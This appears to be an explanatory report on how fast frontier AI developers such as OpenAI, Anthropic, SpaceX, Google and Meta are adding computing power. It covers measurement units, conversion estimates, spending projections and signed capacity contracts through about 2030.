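# How fast AI companies can add computing power from 2025 to 2035, and when the growth will slow

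## How a company's computing power is measured

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and a few other companies train large AI models on specialised chips, then run the finished models on more of these chips. The industry uses "compute" to mean both the chips' computing power and the total calculation they perform. More compute has generally gone with more capable models and more customers served. The largest developers have roughly tripled or quadrupled their compute each year since 2023, and several plan to continue at that rate until about 2028. That growth can't last to 2035, because quadrupling every year for ten years would make a company's compute about a million times larger. Forecasters disagree about when the growth will slow and whether money, chips or construction time will slow it.

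Some of that disagreement is only about units. Two people can both be right when one says a company has 3 gigawatts and the other says it has 6 on the same date.

### Gigawatts, H100-equivalents and FLOP

Companies mostly describe their computing power in gigawatts (GW). A gigawatt is a billion watts, and it measures how fast a data centre uses electricity. Companies use this unit because developers have to secure power from utilities and landlords, often years ahead, and because watts can be added up across chips from several makers. SpaceX, which owns the Colossus data centres in Memphis and the AI developer formerly called xAI, reports its "nameplate compute draw". Heffernan, in *SpaceX*, explains this as the number of graphics processing units (GPUs, the most common AI chips) multiplied by the power each one draws. Anthropic expects that training one leading model "will soon require gigawatts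 of power".

Power capacity understates growth in computing power because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. OpenAI's power capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025, but Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the industry, estimated in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that the company's computing power grew about fourfold a year. Analysts such as Epoch AI therefore convert gigawatts into H100-equivalents (H100e). The H100 is an Nvidia chip that can perform at most 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and a chip with twice that peak counts as two H100e. This measure compares only the chips' rated peak speeds, so it doesn't account for memory, networking or how much the chips are used.

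Researchers who write about training use a third unit, the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation. They measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s) and the size of a training run in total FLOP. Many chips running for a short time can perform the same number of FLOP as fewer chips running for longer.

### From 1.9 gigawatts to 1.7 million H100e

OpenAI disclosed that it used about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. To convert this figure, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) first allows for rounding, possible errors, and a 10% chance that OpenAI meant the power of whole sites rather than just the computing equipment. These adjustments nearly cancel out, giving a median of 1,950 megawatts (MW) for the computing equipment.

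OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia chips on long contracts, so to estimate which chips its power runs, Epoch AI assumes that each year's additions match what Nvidia was selling at the time, with a delay of half a quarter to two quarters for installation. It then divides a typical server's power by its number of chips and adds about 14% for other equipment. The last column below is calculated by division.

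| Chip | Power per chip, with other equipment | H100e per chip | H100e per MW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 1,453 W | 1.00 | 688 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2,090 W | 2.53 | 1,210 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 871 W | 0.66 | 754 |

If all 1,950 MW fed H100s, OpenAI would have had 1.34 million H100e. With GB200s alone it would have had 2.36 million. Epoch AI's estimate of the mix is about three chips of the H100 generation to every two of the GB200's, which averages 945 H100e per MW:

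1,950 MW × 945 H100e per MW ≈ 1.84 million H100e

Epoch AI's full model gives a median estimate of 1.74 million, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The shortcut's estimate is probably too high because it doesn't account for the A100s in the fleet, an older Nvidia chip that does less computation per watt.

OpenAI's spending provides a partly independent check on the estimate from power. The company reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Dividing its spending rate at the end of the year by the going rental price of a chip-hour gives 1.64 million H100e, which is close to the estimate from power. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024 (384,000 H100e from power, 506,000 from spending), so the growth rate over 2025 depends on which method is used.

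Going from gigawatts to FLOP takes two more assumptions, the length of the run and how much of the chips' peak speed the training software actually uses. Take 1 GW of GB200 racks. A rack holds 72 chip packages with two compute dies each (a die is the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic) and draws 140 to 180 kilowatts, plus perhaps 10% for networking. One gigawatt therefore runs between 730,000 and 930,000 dies. Epoch AI's power figure for the GB200 implies slightly more, about 957,000. Each die performs up to 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s in the 8-bit format known as FP8. Three months is about 7.9 million seconds, and 40% is a common assumption for utilisation:

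730,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.9 × 10^6 ≈ 5.8 × 10^27 FLOP

930,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.9 × 10^6 ≈ 7.3 × 10^27 FLOP

For scale, rumours about the cluster that trained OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, imply roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about 300 times less.

### What a figure in gigawatts may be counting

News reports often blur five distinctions. One is between the compute stock, meaning everything a company can use on a given date, and the yearly addition to it. OpenAI's stock grew from 0.6 to 1.9 GW during 2025, an addition of 1.3 GW, compared with 0.4 GW the year before. If it then added 1.3 GW every year, the additions would no longer be growing, but the stock would still rise by 68% in the first year and 41% in the second. A prediction that "growth will slow" could therefore refer to either the stock or the yearly additions.

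The amount of computing power a company owns is a poor measure of how much it uses. Cloud partners own virtually all the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic run on. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and that by the end of June it had signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet begun. Even its new "Anthropic Direct" data centres rely on leases, with partners providing the site, the power and the operations, under the plan described in *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (UA.News). Google, by contrast, owns far more computing power than its AI lab, Google DeepMind, uses. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned 5 million H100e of chips at the end of 2025, of which about 3.4 million were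 running and only about 1.6 million served Google DeepMind. Google rents some of the rest to Anthropic, so adding Google's chips to Anthropic's compute counts the rented chips twice.

Cloud companies also use compute to serve a developer's models to their own customers. Microsoft serves OpenAI's models this way, using perhaps up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI has itself. Epoch AI leaves this compute out of OpenAI's total. It serves OpenAI's models to paying users, but OpenAI can't switch it to research and, since a renegotiation in April 2026, gets no share of the revenue. Epoch AI includes the equivalent compute in Anthropic's total, where it made up roughly 10% in 2025, because Anthropic pays for it and books all the revenue. First-party compute, which a developer controls whether it owns or rents it, is the better measure for questions about research and training.

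Power can be reported as IT power, which feeds the servers and networking, or as site power, which also includes cooling and electrical losses. Site power is about 1.1 to 1.7 times IT power. If OpenAI's 1.9 GW were site power, the company would have had only a little over 1 million H100e. Epoch AI finds that surprisingly low, which is one reason it interprets the figure as IT power.

The widest gaps are between announced capacity, contracted capacity, capacity under construction and capacity in operation. In August, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that OpenAI had leased a 10 GW campus. That is about five times the total power the company was using eight months earlier. Anthropic has an agreement with Amazon for "up to 5 gigawatts" and expects nearly 1 GW of it to be online by the end of 2026. In November, Elon Musk said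 that Anthropic would probably want another 10 GW from SpaceX. No contract exists for that 10 GW, as IBTimes UK pointed out in *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*, and either side can cancel the existing agreements on 90 days' notice after early 2027.

Some announced deals never happen. The cloud company TensorWave was to lease up to 650 MW at a Texas campus, but the lease lapsed after the two sides missed their deadline. TensorWave has since contracted to supply OpenAI with 457 MW from other sites, starting in the first half of 2027 and finishing by early 2028, according to ServerNews (*OpenAI арендует у TensorWave 457 МВт ИИ-мощностей на базе AMD Instinct*).

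It is hard to tell from outside when chips start running. Epoch AI used satellite images and SpaceX's disclosures to estimate a one-in-three chance that any of the second batch of 110,000 chips at Colossus 2 were running on the last day of 2025. World totals are uncertain for the same reason. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by then, but only about 16 million were operating if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six.

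Dollar totals are just as inconsistent. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) takes its figure from the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) adds up the deals named in the same prospectus and gets $782 to $807 billion, but that sum mixes guaranteed minimums with upper limits and estimates.

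This helps explain why estimates of Anthropic's computing power at the end of 2026 differ. An OpenAI memo put it at 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, and growth of 2.5 to 3 times would bring it to between 3.5 and 4.2 GW. Dylan Patel of the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis expected 5 or 6 GW, but he included models served through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In the same interview he also gave a figure of more than 2 GW, which probably covers only what Anthropic controls. Parekh (2026) published a chart in *AI* in October that shows 5 GW.

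Suppose Anthropic controls 3.5 GW of IT power. If cloud partners use another quarter as much to serve its models, the total is 4.4 GW, and if the sites draw 1.3 times their IT power, the total is 5.7 GW. These three figures differ only in what they count. Definitions probably don't explain the whole spread, though. A quarter is well above Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of Anthropic's cloud-served share, so some of the difference likely reflects real disagreement about how quickly sites will open.

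### Spending times price-performance

Most projections of compute rest on one identity:

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

Growth in the computing power a company buys is the growth in its spending multiplied by the growth in price-performance, the computing power a dollar buys. Epoch AI applies this to the large cloud companies, whose capital expenditure (money for chips, buildings and power equipment that last several years) has been growing about 70% a year. If a dollar buys 30% more computing power each year, the computing power they buy grows to 1.7 × 1.3, or about 2.2, times the previous year's amount. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites a later Epoch AI analysis in which price-performance improves faster, by 49% a year, and at that rate the multiple is about 2.5.

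For a company that buys its chips, the identity describes the computing power added each year, because this year's capital expenditure pays only for this year's chips. A company that rents pays every year for everything it uses, so growth in its bill roughly tracks growth in its total computing power. The match is inexact because old contracts keep their old prices. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, put its compute bill for 2026 at $50 billion in testimony, about three times the bill for 2025. Multiplying that increase by 1.3 gives about fourfold growth in OpenAI's compute.

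The identity requires anyone who forecasts fast growth to specify whether that growth will come from the money or the chips, but it can't be used by itself to make a forecast.

### What the compute is for

Developers divide their compute among experiments, training and inference. Experiments are the many smaller runs that test research ideas. Training here means the large runs that produce a model for release. Inference means running a trained model, usually to answer users. Experiments and training together make up research and development (R&D) compute.

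About half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025 went to R&D, or some 900,000 H100e on Epoch AI's figures. Anthropic's R&D share is larger. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware calculates that $2.38 billion (27%) of this went to serving customers, at most $640 million to free access, and at least $5.93 billion (66%) to training, research and internal use. Internal use is hard to classify, because an Anthropic engineer who has Claude write code is running inference, but for R&D.

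Anthropic doesn't separate experiments from training, so we can only guess what share goes into a single large run. The largest runs for 2026 models probably used around 300 MW of each company's 1 to 2 GW. The calculation above of what a gigawatt yields in three months therefore applies to a company with several gigawatts in total. A company can also make one run larger for a while without expanding its fleet, by giving the run a bigger share or more time.

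Forecasters care about computing power largely because more of it might bring transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This definition doesn't require any particular design or test score. Many forecasts use other milestones, such as artificial general intelligence (roughly, a system that matches people at most intellectual work), the full automation of AI research, or the length of task that a system can complete reliably. Those could arrive years before the economy changes as much as it did in the Industrial Revolution, or conceivably without such a change following, so a date for one of them is not a date for transformative AI.

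## The computing power OpenAI and Anthropic have and have contracted for

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use, so their contracts show roughly what they expect to add over the next few years. OpenAI has published its past power capacity, but Anthropic hasn't, so outsiders have had to infer Anthropic's capacity from its bills, the data centres Amazon built for it and a competitor's estimate.

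### Capacity up to 2026

The H100e figures below are Epoch AI's median estimates, with the 2023 figure rounded.

| End of | OpenAI, power | OpenAI, H100e | Anthropic, power | Anthropic, H100e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 100,000 | no estimate | no estimate |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 384,000 | about 0.3 GW | 209,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.74 million | 1.4 GW | 1.19 million |

Anthropic's 0.3 GW is converted from the H100e estimate, using the H100's power use. The 1.4 GW comes from a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, and OpenAI had an obvious reason to understate Anthropic's capacity. Epoch AI relies on the memo because it has no more direct source, but it uses a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW, which implies that Anthropic has between 840,000 and 1.72 million H100e.

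Amazon's construction supports a figure of a million or more. By the end of 2025, Amazon had installed about 700,000 of its Trainium2 chips (470,000 H100e) at Project Rainier, a campus in Indiana that it built for Anthropic. Another Amazon site, in Mississippi, has about 200,000 H100e and probably serves Anthropic too. Anthropic also rents many Nvidia chips and tensor processing units (TPUs, Google's own AI chips).

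Anthropic's spending suggests a smaller fleet than the memo does. The company reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% of what OpenAI spent, whereas the memo puts its power at 74% of OpenAI's. Business Standard's *Anthropic may spend $750 billion on computing costs as IPO plans advance* gives a figure of $7.3 billion from a draft of Anthropic's prospectus, which narrows the gap only slightly. Epoch AI suggests two plausible explanations: much of the capacity may have arrived late in the year, and Trainium chips and TPUs may be cheaper to rent than Nvidia's.

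On the median estimates, Anthropic's compute grew 5.7-fold during 2025 and OpenAI's grew 4.5-fold. The estimate for Anthropic is uncertain enough that OpenAI's compute could have grown faster.

There is less evidence for 2026. Anthropic's prospectus contains no gigawatt figures, and Epoch AI's estimates for both companies, published in September, stop at the end of 2025. Anthropic's spending gives a rough idea of how much computing power it had in mid-2026. It spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter, or $22.4 billion at a yearly rate. At the August 2025 price for long rental contracts, about $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour, that would rent 1.6 to 2.0 million H100e. Rental prices rose by about 30% in 2026. If Anthropic had paid the higher prices for all its compute, it would have had only 1.2 to 1.5 million H100e.

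The bottom of that range would mean almost no growth in six months, which is hard to believe. Project Rainier alone grew from just over 600 megawatts (MW) in late 2025 to 910 MW by October 2026, according to Heffernan's reading of Epoch AI's database. Older contracts also keep their original prices, so a figure between 1.5 and 2 million seems more likely.

There is no comparable mid-year bill for OpenAI. The main evidence is Brockman's statement that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026, and outside forecasts of 5 to 6 GW by the end of the year.

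### What OpenAI plans to spend

OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts. Epoch AI uses 12 GW at the end of 2027 as an example. To reach that from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, OpenAI's power capacity would have to grow 2.5 times a year, which is slower than in 2024 and 2025, when it tripled each year. However, the company would have to add about 10 GW in two years, compared with 1.7 GW in the previous two.

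OpenAI's spending projection extends further, to 2030, and the company has kept raising it. It was about $600 billion until the summer of 2026. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in July that OpenAI had raised it to $750 billion, and the *New York Times* repeated that number in September, as 鲍 and 张 recount in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元*. The projection has reportedly risen again since, to $856 billion, though in November *OpenAI оплатит электричество своих дата-центров* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, still gave the older figure of $600 billion.

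The $750 billion in the headline on 鲍 and 张's article is much more likely to be a running total up to 2030 than the amount for 2030 alone. The iXBT article describes the $600 billion as a running total. The *Journal* called the $750 billion a forecast of cloud infrastructure spending, so it should consist mostly of rent. It is unclear whether it also covers the sites that OpenAI finances itself, such as one in Georgia.

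The next table shows what each total would imply if it covers 2026 to 2030 and annual spending grows at a constant rate from the $50 billion bill for 2026. The last column multiplies spending growth by the two earlier estimates of price-performance growth, 30% and 49% a year.

| Total, 2026–2030 | Spending growth per year | Bill in 2030 | Compute growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $600 billion | 45% | $220 billion | 1.9 to 2.2 times |
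| $750 billion | 57% | $304 billion | 2.0 to 2.3 times |
| $856 billion | 65% | $366 billion | 2.1 to 2.5 times |

OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year, so even the largest of these budgets implies a marked slowdown before 2030. The slowdown could be abrupt. If OpenAI tripled its compute spending again in 2027, to $150 billion, the $750 billion budget would have $550 billion left for the following three years. That is an average of $183 billion a year, so spending would almost stop growing.

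This projection is probably the best evidence of what OpenAI expects, but it is weak evidence of a limit. OpenAI has reportedly raised it twice, by about 43% in total, and would presumably raise it again if revenue allowed.

### What Anthropic has agreed to pay

The published totals for Anthropic are mostly signed obligations, and they vary a great deal because they count different things. In September, a headline on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn put Anthropic's deals at $517 billion in eleven months. Anthropic signed the deals in that time, but the payments stretch over many years. Later that month, Reuters reported the total as at least $518 billion in spending over a decade. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, Reuters drew on a confidential draft of the prospectus, and Anthropic would owe about 80% of the money whether or not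 it used the capacity.

Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* describes a later draft, with over $600 billion in commitments and another $150 billion under negotiation. Business Standard's headline figure of $750 billion combines these two amounts and is unrelated to OpenAI's projection of the same size. The most complete figure comes from an amendment that Anthropic filed on 10 November, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) summarises.

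| Total | What it counts |
| --- | --- |
| $517 billion | Deals signed within eleven months, as of early September |
| $518 billion | Least expected spending over a decade, from a confidential draft |
| $750 billion | Over $600 billion committed, plus $150 billion under negotiation |
| $542–567 billion | $417 billion in signed agreements, plus $125–150 billion of capacity for 2028–2031 |
| $900.9 billion | All purchase and lease obligations up to 2045, mostly for computing |

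UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* dates the $417 billion to the end of 2025. That seems inconsistent with Tom's Hardware, which put Anthropic's minimum purchases as of that date at about $55 billion.

The November total of $900.9 billion, however, agrees fairly well with other evidence. Tom's Hardware reports minimum purchase commitments of $265.6 billion by the end of June 2026, excluding equipment leases, and roughly $245 billion in new commitments since then. Adding the $321.4 billion of leases that Anthropic had signed but not begun by June gives $832 billion, or 92% of the November total.

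The pace of growth depends more on the timing of the payments than on their total. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026, about three times its annualized spending in the second quarter. It expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. If that includes the $70.7 billion, the remaining $381 billion falls between October 2027 and December 2030 and averages $117 billion a year. Existing contracts would therefore triple Anthropic's spending within about a year, then raise it by roughly another two-thirds, on average, over the next three years.

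Anthropic will probably sign more contracts for computing power. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans its purchases around a low-growth case, near the 10th percentile of what it thinks possible, so that it can still pay if demand disappoints. Its commitments have grown enormously since then. If he still follows that rule, they reflect what he thinks Anthropic could afford in a bad outcome.

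### The main contracts

OpenAI has agreements with Oracle totaling 6 GW, most of it still in development. Its agreement with Amazon is worth $138 billion over eight years and includes 2 GW of Trainium chips. It has promised to spend another $250 billion with Microsoft, but neither company has published a schedule or a size in gigawatts. Broadcom, which helps other companies design their own AI chips, plans to deploy 1.3 GW of OpenAI's first in-house chip during its 2027 financial year.

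OpenAI's two largest sites are further off. SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, is building the 10 GW campus in Ohio that OpenAI has leased for 20 years. Deutscher reports that the first 800 MW should open in 2028 and that construction will run through 2032. OpenAI also plans a 3.2 GW site in southeastern Georgia for 2028. It will lead the design and financing of that site itself, which it hopes will make construction faster and cheaper. *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* puts the Georgia site's cost at $30 billion or more, excluding chips.

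Sources disagree about the size of Anthropic's largest chip deal. Anthropic (2026) announced only "multiple gigawatts" of TPU capacity from Google and Broadcom, starting in 2027. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* gives about 3.5 GW between 2027 and 2031, while Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* gives 5 GW. The 3.5 GW may be the part that Broadcom supplies, so adding the two figures could count the same capacity twice.

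In the table, "contracted" means that the companies have signed but that the capacity was not yet running, as far as the sources show.

| Customer and supplier | Size | Due | Status | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: Oracle | 6 GW | No overall date | Mostly in development | 鲍 and 张 |
| OpenAI: Microsoft | $250 billion | No schedule | Contracted | 鲍 and 张 |
| OpenAI: Amazon | $138 billion, including 2 GW of Trainium | Over eight years | Contracted | 鲍 and 张 |
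| OpenAI: Broadcom | 1.3 GW of chips | Financial year 2027 | Contracted; needs buildings | 鲍 and 张 |
| OpenAI: TensorWave, with AMD chips | 457 MW | First half of 2027 to early 2028 | Contracted | ServerNews |
| OpenAI: SB Energy, Ohio, with Nvidia chips | 10 GW | 800 MW in 2028, the rest by 2032 | Leased; under construction | Deutscher |
| OpenAI: own site, Georgia | 3.2 GW | 2028 | Planned | *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* |
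| Anthropic: Amazon | Up to 5 GW; at least $110 billion | Nearly 1 GW by end of 2026; contract to 2036 | Minimum contracted, the rest optional | Tom's Hardware |
| Anthropic: Google and Broadcom | 3.5 to 5 GW | 2027 to 2031 | Contracted | InterCapital |
| Anthropic: Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to 2033 | Contracted | Tom's Hardware |
| Anthropic: AMD | Up to 2 GW | From 2027 | Partly optional | *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* |
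| Anthropic: Nscale and Lambda, with Nvidia chips | Up to $85.9 billion | To 2033 and 2034 | Contracted, partly conditional | Tom's Hardware |
| Anthropic: SpaceX, including Colossus 1 | Over 300 MW at Colossus 1 | Full delivery in December 2026 | Partly operating; cancellable from 2027 | Heffernan |

Adding up the whole table would count some gigawatts twice, because some of these contracts buy chips and others provide the buildings that house them. Nvidia has no row for this reason. It is guaranteeing the finance for the first 4.25 GW in Ohio, and its chips will fill the campus. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) describes a six-year supply of AMD's MI455X chips, but this is part of a partnership that OpenAI and AMD had already announced. Broadcom's 1.3 GW of chips also has to go into a data centre, and Broadcom has warned that when they start running will depend on land, power and finished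 building shells.

Anthropic's TPUs are the hardest to track. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a roughly $36 billion loan to a specially created company, which buys TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for data centres in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. The same chips could therefore appear in the announcement with Google, Broadcom's leases, the loan and the lease on the building. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Anthropic has also leased a 401 MW campus in Kentucky for delivery across 2027 and 2028. The table leaves this campus out because it may well house chips already counted in another row.

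Counting only the agreements that come with a building avoids double counting OpenAI's computing power. Oracle, Amazon, TensorWave, Ohio and Georgia add up to 21.7 GW, not including whatever Microsoft supplies. Some of Oracle's share was probably already running at the end of 2025. The 10 GW figure for Ohio may also be too high because it refers to new power supply for the site, which would run between 6 and 9 GW of computing equipment at the usual ratios of site power to IT power.

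Adding up Anthropic's deals with its chip suppliers gives a better estimate of its total. The deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, and AMD come to between 10.5 and 12 GW, but much of that is quoted as "up to" a given amount. Anthropic has guaranteed Amazon at least $110 billion over ten years, or $11 billion a year. In 2025 OpenAI paid about $13 billion for each gigawatt it used for a year, and Anthropic paid about $9 billion (dividing each bill by average capacity over the year). At those prices, the guaranteed minimum pays for roughly 1 GW of the 5 GW in the Amazon deal. According to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, even the minimums fall due only as the clouds deliver capacity, so a late data centre delays Anthropic's payments as well as its compute.

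### What the contracts would add each year

Few of the contracts have yearly schedules, so any year-by-year estimate needs assumptions. The estimate below for OpenAI uses 5.5 GW at the end of 2026, which is the middle of the outside forecasts, and 12 GW at the end of 2027, which is Epoch AI's example. After that, it adds only the two sites with opening dates. Georgia opens in full in 2028, and Ohio opens 800 MW that year and then an equal amount each year until 2032.

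Anthropic's projected path starts from 3.9 GW of first-party compute at the end of 2026, near the middle of the 3.5 to 4.2 GW range estimated earlier. Amazon's remaining 4 GW and AMD's 2 GW arrive evenly from 2027 to 2030, and the TPUs arrive evenly from 2027 to 2031. The contracts with Microsoft, Nscale and Lambda, together worth about $20 billion a year, add perhaps another 1.5 GW from 2027 to 2030.

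| Year | OpenAI adds | OpenAI's stock at year-end | Anthropic adds | Anthropic's stock at year-end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | 3.6 GW | 5.5 GW | 2.5 GW | 3.9 GW |
| 2027 | 6.5 GW | 12.0 GW | 2.8 GW | 6.7 GW |
| 2028 | 4.0 GW | 16.0 GW | 2.8 GW | 9.5 GW |
| 2029 | 2.3 GW | 18.3 GW | 2.8 GW | 12.3 GW |
| 2030 | 2.3 GW | 20.6 GW | 2.8 GW | 15.1 GW |

Payments give a rough check. At $9 billion to $13 billion per gigawatt-year, Anthropic's $117 billion a year would pay for an average of 9 to 13 GW between late 2027 and 2030, which matches the path. OpenAI's implied bill of $304 billion in 2030 would pay for about 23 GW, somewhat more than the named sites provide. Microsoft could supply the difference.

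On this path, OpenAI's power capacity nearly triples in 2026 and more than doubles in 2027, then grows by a third in 2028 and by less than 15% a year afterwards. Growth probably slows mostly because contracts for the later years haven't been signed yet. Anthropic says it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it would have little reason to settle its 2029 purchases by the end of 2026. Very large campuses must be arranged further ahead, which is why OpenAI has already made commitments in Ohio. The figures for 2029 and 2030 are closer to a minimum than a forecast, provided that suppliers deliver on time and Anthropic takes up its options.

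The figure for 2027 is the most doubtful. OpenAI would have to add five times as much capacity that year as it did in 2025. Adding Oracle's 6 GW, Amazon's 2 GW and TensorWave's 457 MW to the 1.9 GW OpenAI already had would bring it to 10.4 GW, but only if Oracle and Amazon delivered everything by the end of 2027 and none of Oracle's 6 GW was already running in 2025. Neither company has promised to meet that deadline in the agreements described here. If half of Oracle's capacity were a year late, up to 3 GW of the 2027 addition would move to 2028.

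Few of these contracts are known to have slipped or shrunk so far. The clearest failure, TensorWave's lapsed lease in Texas, doesn't seem to have hurt OpenAI. Compute Forecast's *OpenAI's Chris Malone Departs as Data Center Strategy Shifts* describes OpenAI retreating from Stargate, its programme of dedicated data centres, and moving towards renting from cloud companies. It is a weak source, and OpenAI is taking on more of the work itself in the Georgia project, which suggests otherwise.

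The Georgia site could still deliver less than its headline 3.2 GW. OpenAI has an agreement with Georgia Power for a planned site in Effingham County, which appears to be the same one. The agreement lets the utility cut the supply by up to 1,000 MW, nearly a third of the total, when demand is high, though presumably for only a small part of the year. OpenAI has also promised financial guarantees to protect local electricity customers if it delays, shrinks or cancels a project. It made the promise after voters in ten states had sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballots.

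Anthropic's commitments have grown so far. Its minimum payment to Google rose from $114.5 billion in the first public prospectus to $121.3 billion in the amended one. Its Nvidia capacity is less secure, because either side can end $34.9 billion of the Lambda deal if Lambda fails to secure its building in time, and SpaceX can withdraw from early 2027. Replacing that capacity could be difficult, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly see Anthropic as a competitor and, according to Asianet Newsable, have been unwilling to supply everything it needs.

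## The computing power of SpaceX, Google, Meta and Chinese developers

SpaceX, Google and Meta own most of their chips and have other uses for them, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic. SpaceX leases chips to competitors, Google sells cloud services, and Meta runs recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see. So only part of their compute goes to frontier AI, meaning the research, training and inference for their most capable models.

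Epoch AI has estimated how much compute the AI lab inside each company uses, in H100e:

| Lab | Chips the parent owned, end of 2025 | Lab's compute, end of 2024 | Lab's compute, end of 2025 | 90% range, end of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | 5.0 million | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 2.3 million | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000–1.64 million |
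| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 554,000 in operation | 203,000 | 635,000 | 587,000–787,000 |

SpaceXAI's figure is higher than its parent's, probably because the lab also rents chips elsewhere. By the median estimates, all three labs tripled or quadrupled their compute in 2025, but the 2024 figures for Google and Meta are little better than guesses. Epoch AI calls its own 2024 assumption for DeepMind "fairly unprincipled".

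### SpaceX's capacity in 2026

SpaceX's nameplate draw was 1.4 GW at 30 June 2026, up from 0.4 GW a year earlier, according to its quarterly filing. Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3* reports 1.7 GW at 30 September, up from 0.6 GW a year earlier. Capacity therefore grew 3.5-fold in the year to June and 2.8-fold in the year to September.

Musk listed the chips behind these figures on 25 September, in a post that Heffernan quotes. Colossus 1 had 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 GB200s. Colossus 2 had 110,000 GB200s and 440,000 GB300s, newer Nvidia chips with about the same 8-bit speed as the GB200. By Epoch AI's conversion figures, the chips at both sites come to 1.67 million H100e and draw about 1.56 GW, which is close enough to the reported 1.7 GW to make the list believable.

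Musk expected three more batches of 220,000 GB300s each, one within a week, one in November, and one in late December "if we get lucky". Each batch would add about 0.5 GW and 560,000 H100e.

SpaceX's forecast for the end of 2026 depends on the December batch. In August, SpaceX (2026) told investors that it expected to finish the year with over 2 GW. By October the forecast was around 3 GW, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *SpaceX (Q3 Results)*. Adding Musk's batches to the September list gives 3.0 GW, or 2.5 GW without the December batch. Even without that batch, SpaceX would have to install far more in the fourth quarter than the 0.3 GW it added in the third.

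### The target of 10 gigawatts in 2027

Musk said in August that SpaceX's total at the end of 2027 would be closer to 10 GW than to 5. By October, SpaceX expected to add another 10 GW during 2027, which would bring its total to about 13 GW, according to Hargreaves Lansdown. Even the August target could require more than two million of Nvidia's next-generation Rubin chips, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs*.

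SemiAnalysis makes the most detailed case for believing the August target. In *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026) argue that SpaceX is on track for about 10 GW by the end of 2027. They say they evaluated every site that would suit the company and counted the gas turbines, engines and fuel cells that more than 30 suppliers could deliver each quarter. Only paying subscribers can see the site list and supplier data, so this part of the argument is hard to check.

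The rest of their case is SpaceX's building record. The company built the first 300 MW of Colossus 1 in 122 days and 200 MW of Colossus 2 in six months, both by converting existing buildings. Its power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, grew from 27 turbines (about 495 MW) in February 2026 to 69 (more than 1.2 GW) in July. A new building called Minihard was likely to reach 450 to 500 MW about five months after its frame started to go up in March. It was SpaceX's first large data centre on an empty site, so SpaceX could build the next one faster.

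Minihard is strong evidence that SpaceX can build half a gigawatt quickly. But going from 3 GW to 10 GW in one year would take about 14 buildings of that size, so most of them would have to be built at the same time. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues concede that this "will be a different story", because SpaceX will have to search the whole country for land with easy permits and a gas supply, but they think there are enough such places.

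SpaceX is building more power and cooling than its chips will need, because chips are the expensive part and Musk doesn't want them sitting idle for lack of electricity. He is aiming for 20 GW of both by the end of 2027 but expects about 15 GW, because he assumes a quarter of the projects will run late. Satellite images of 15 GW of turbines and cooling equipment would therefore be weak evidence of how many chips were running. Musk says Nvidia has agreed to supply SpaceX with a "very significant" share of Nvidia's 2027 output, but he also says memory chips are the whole industry's current bottleneck.

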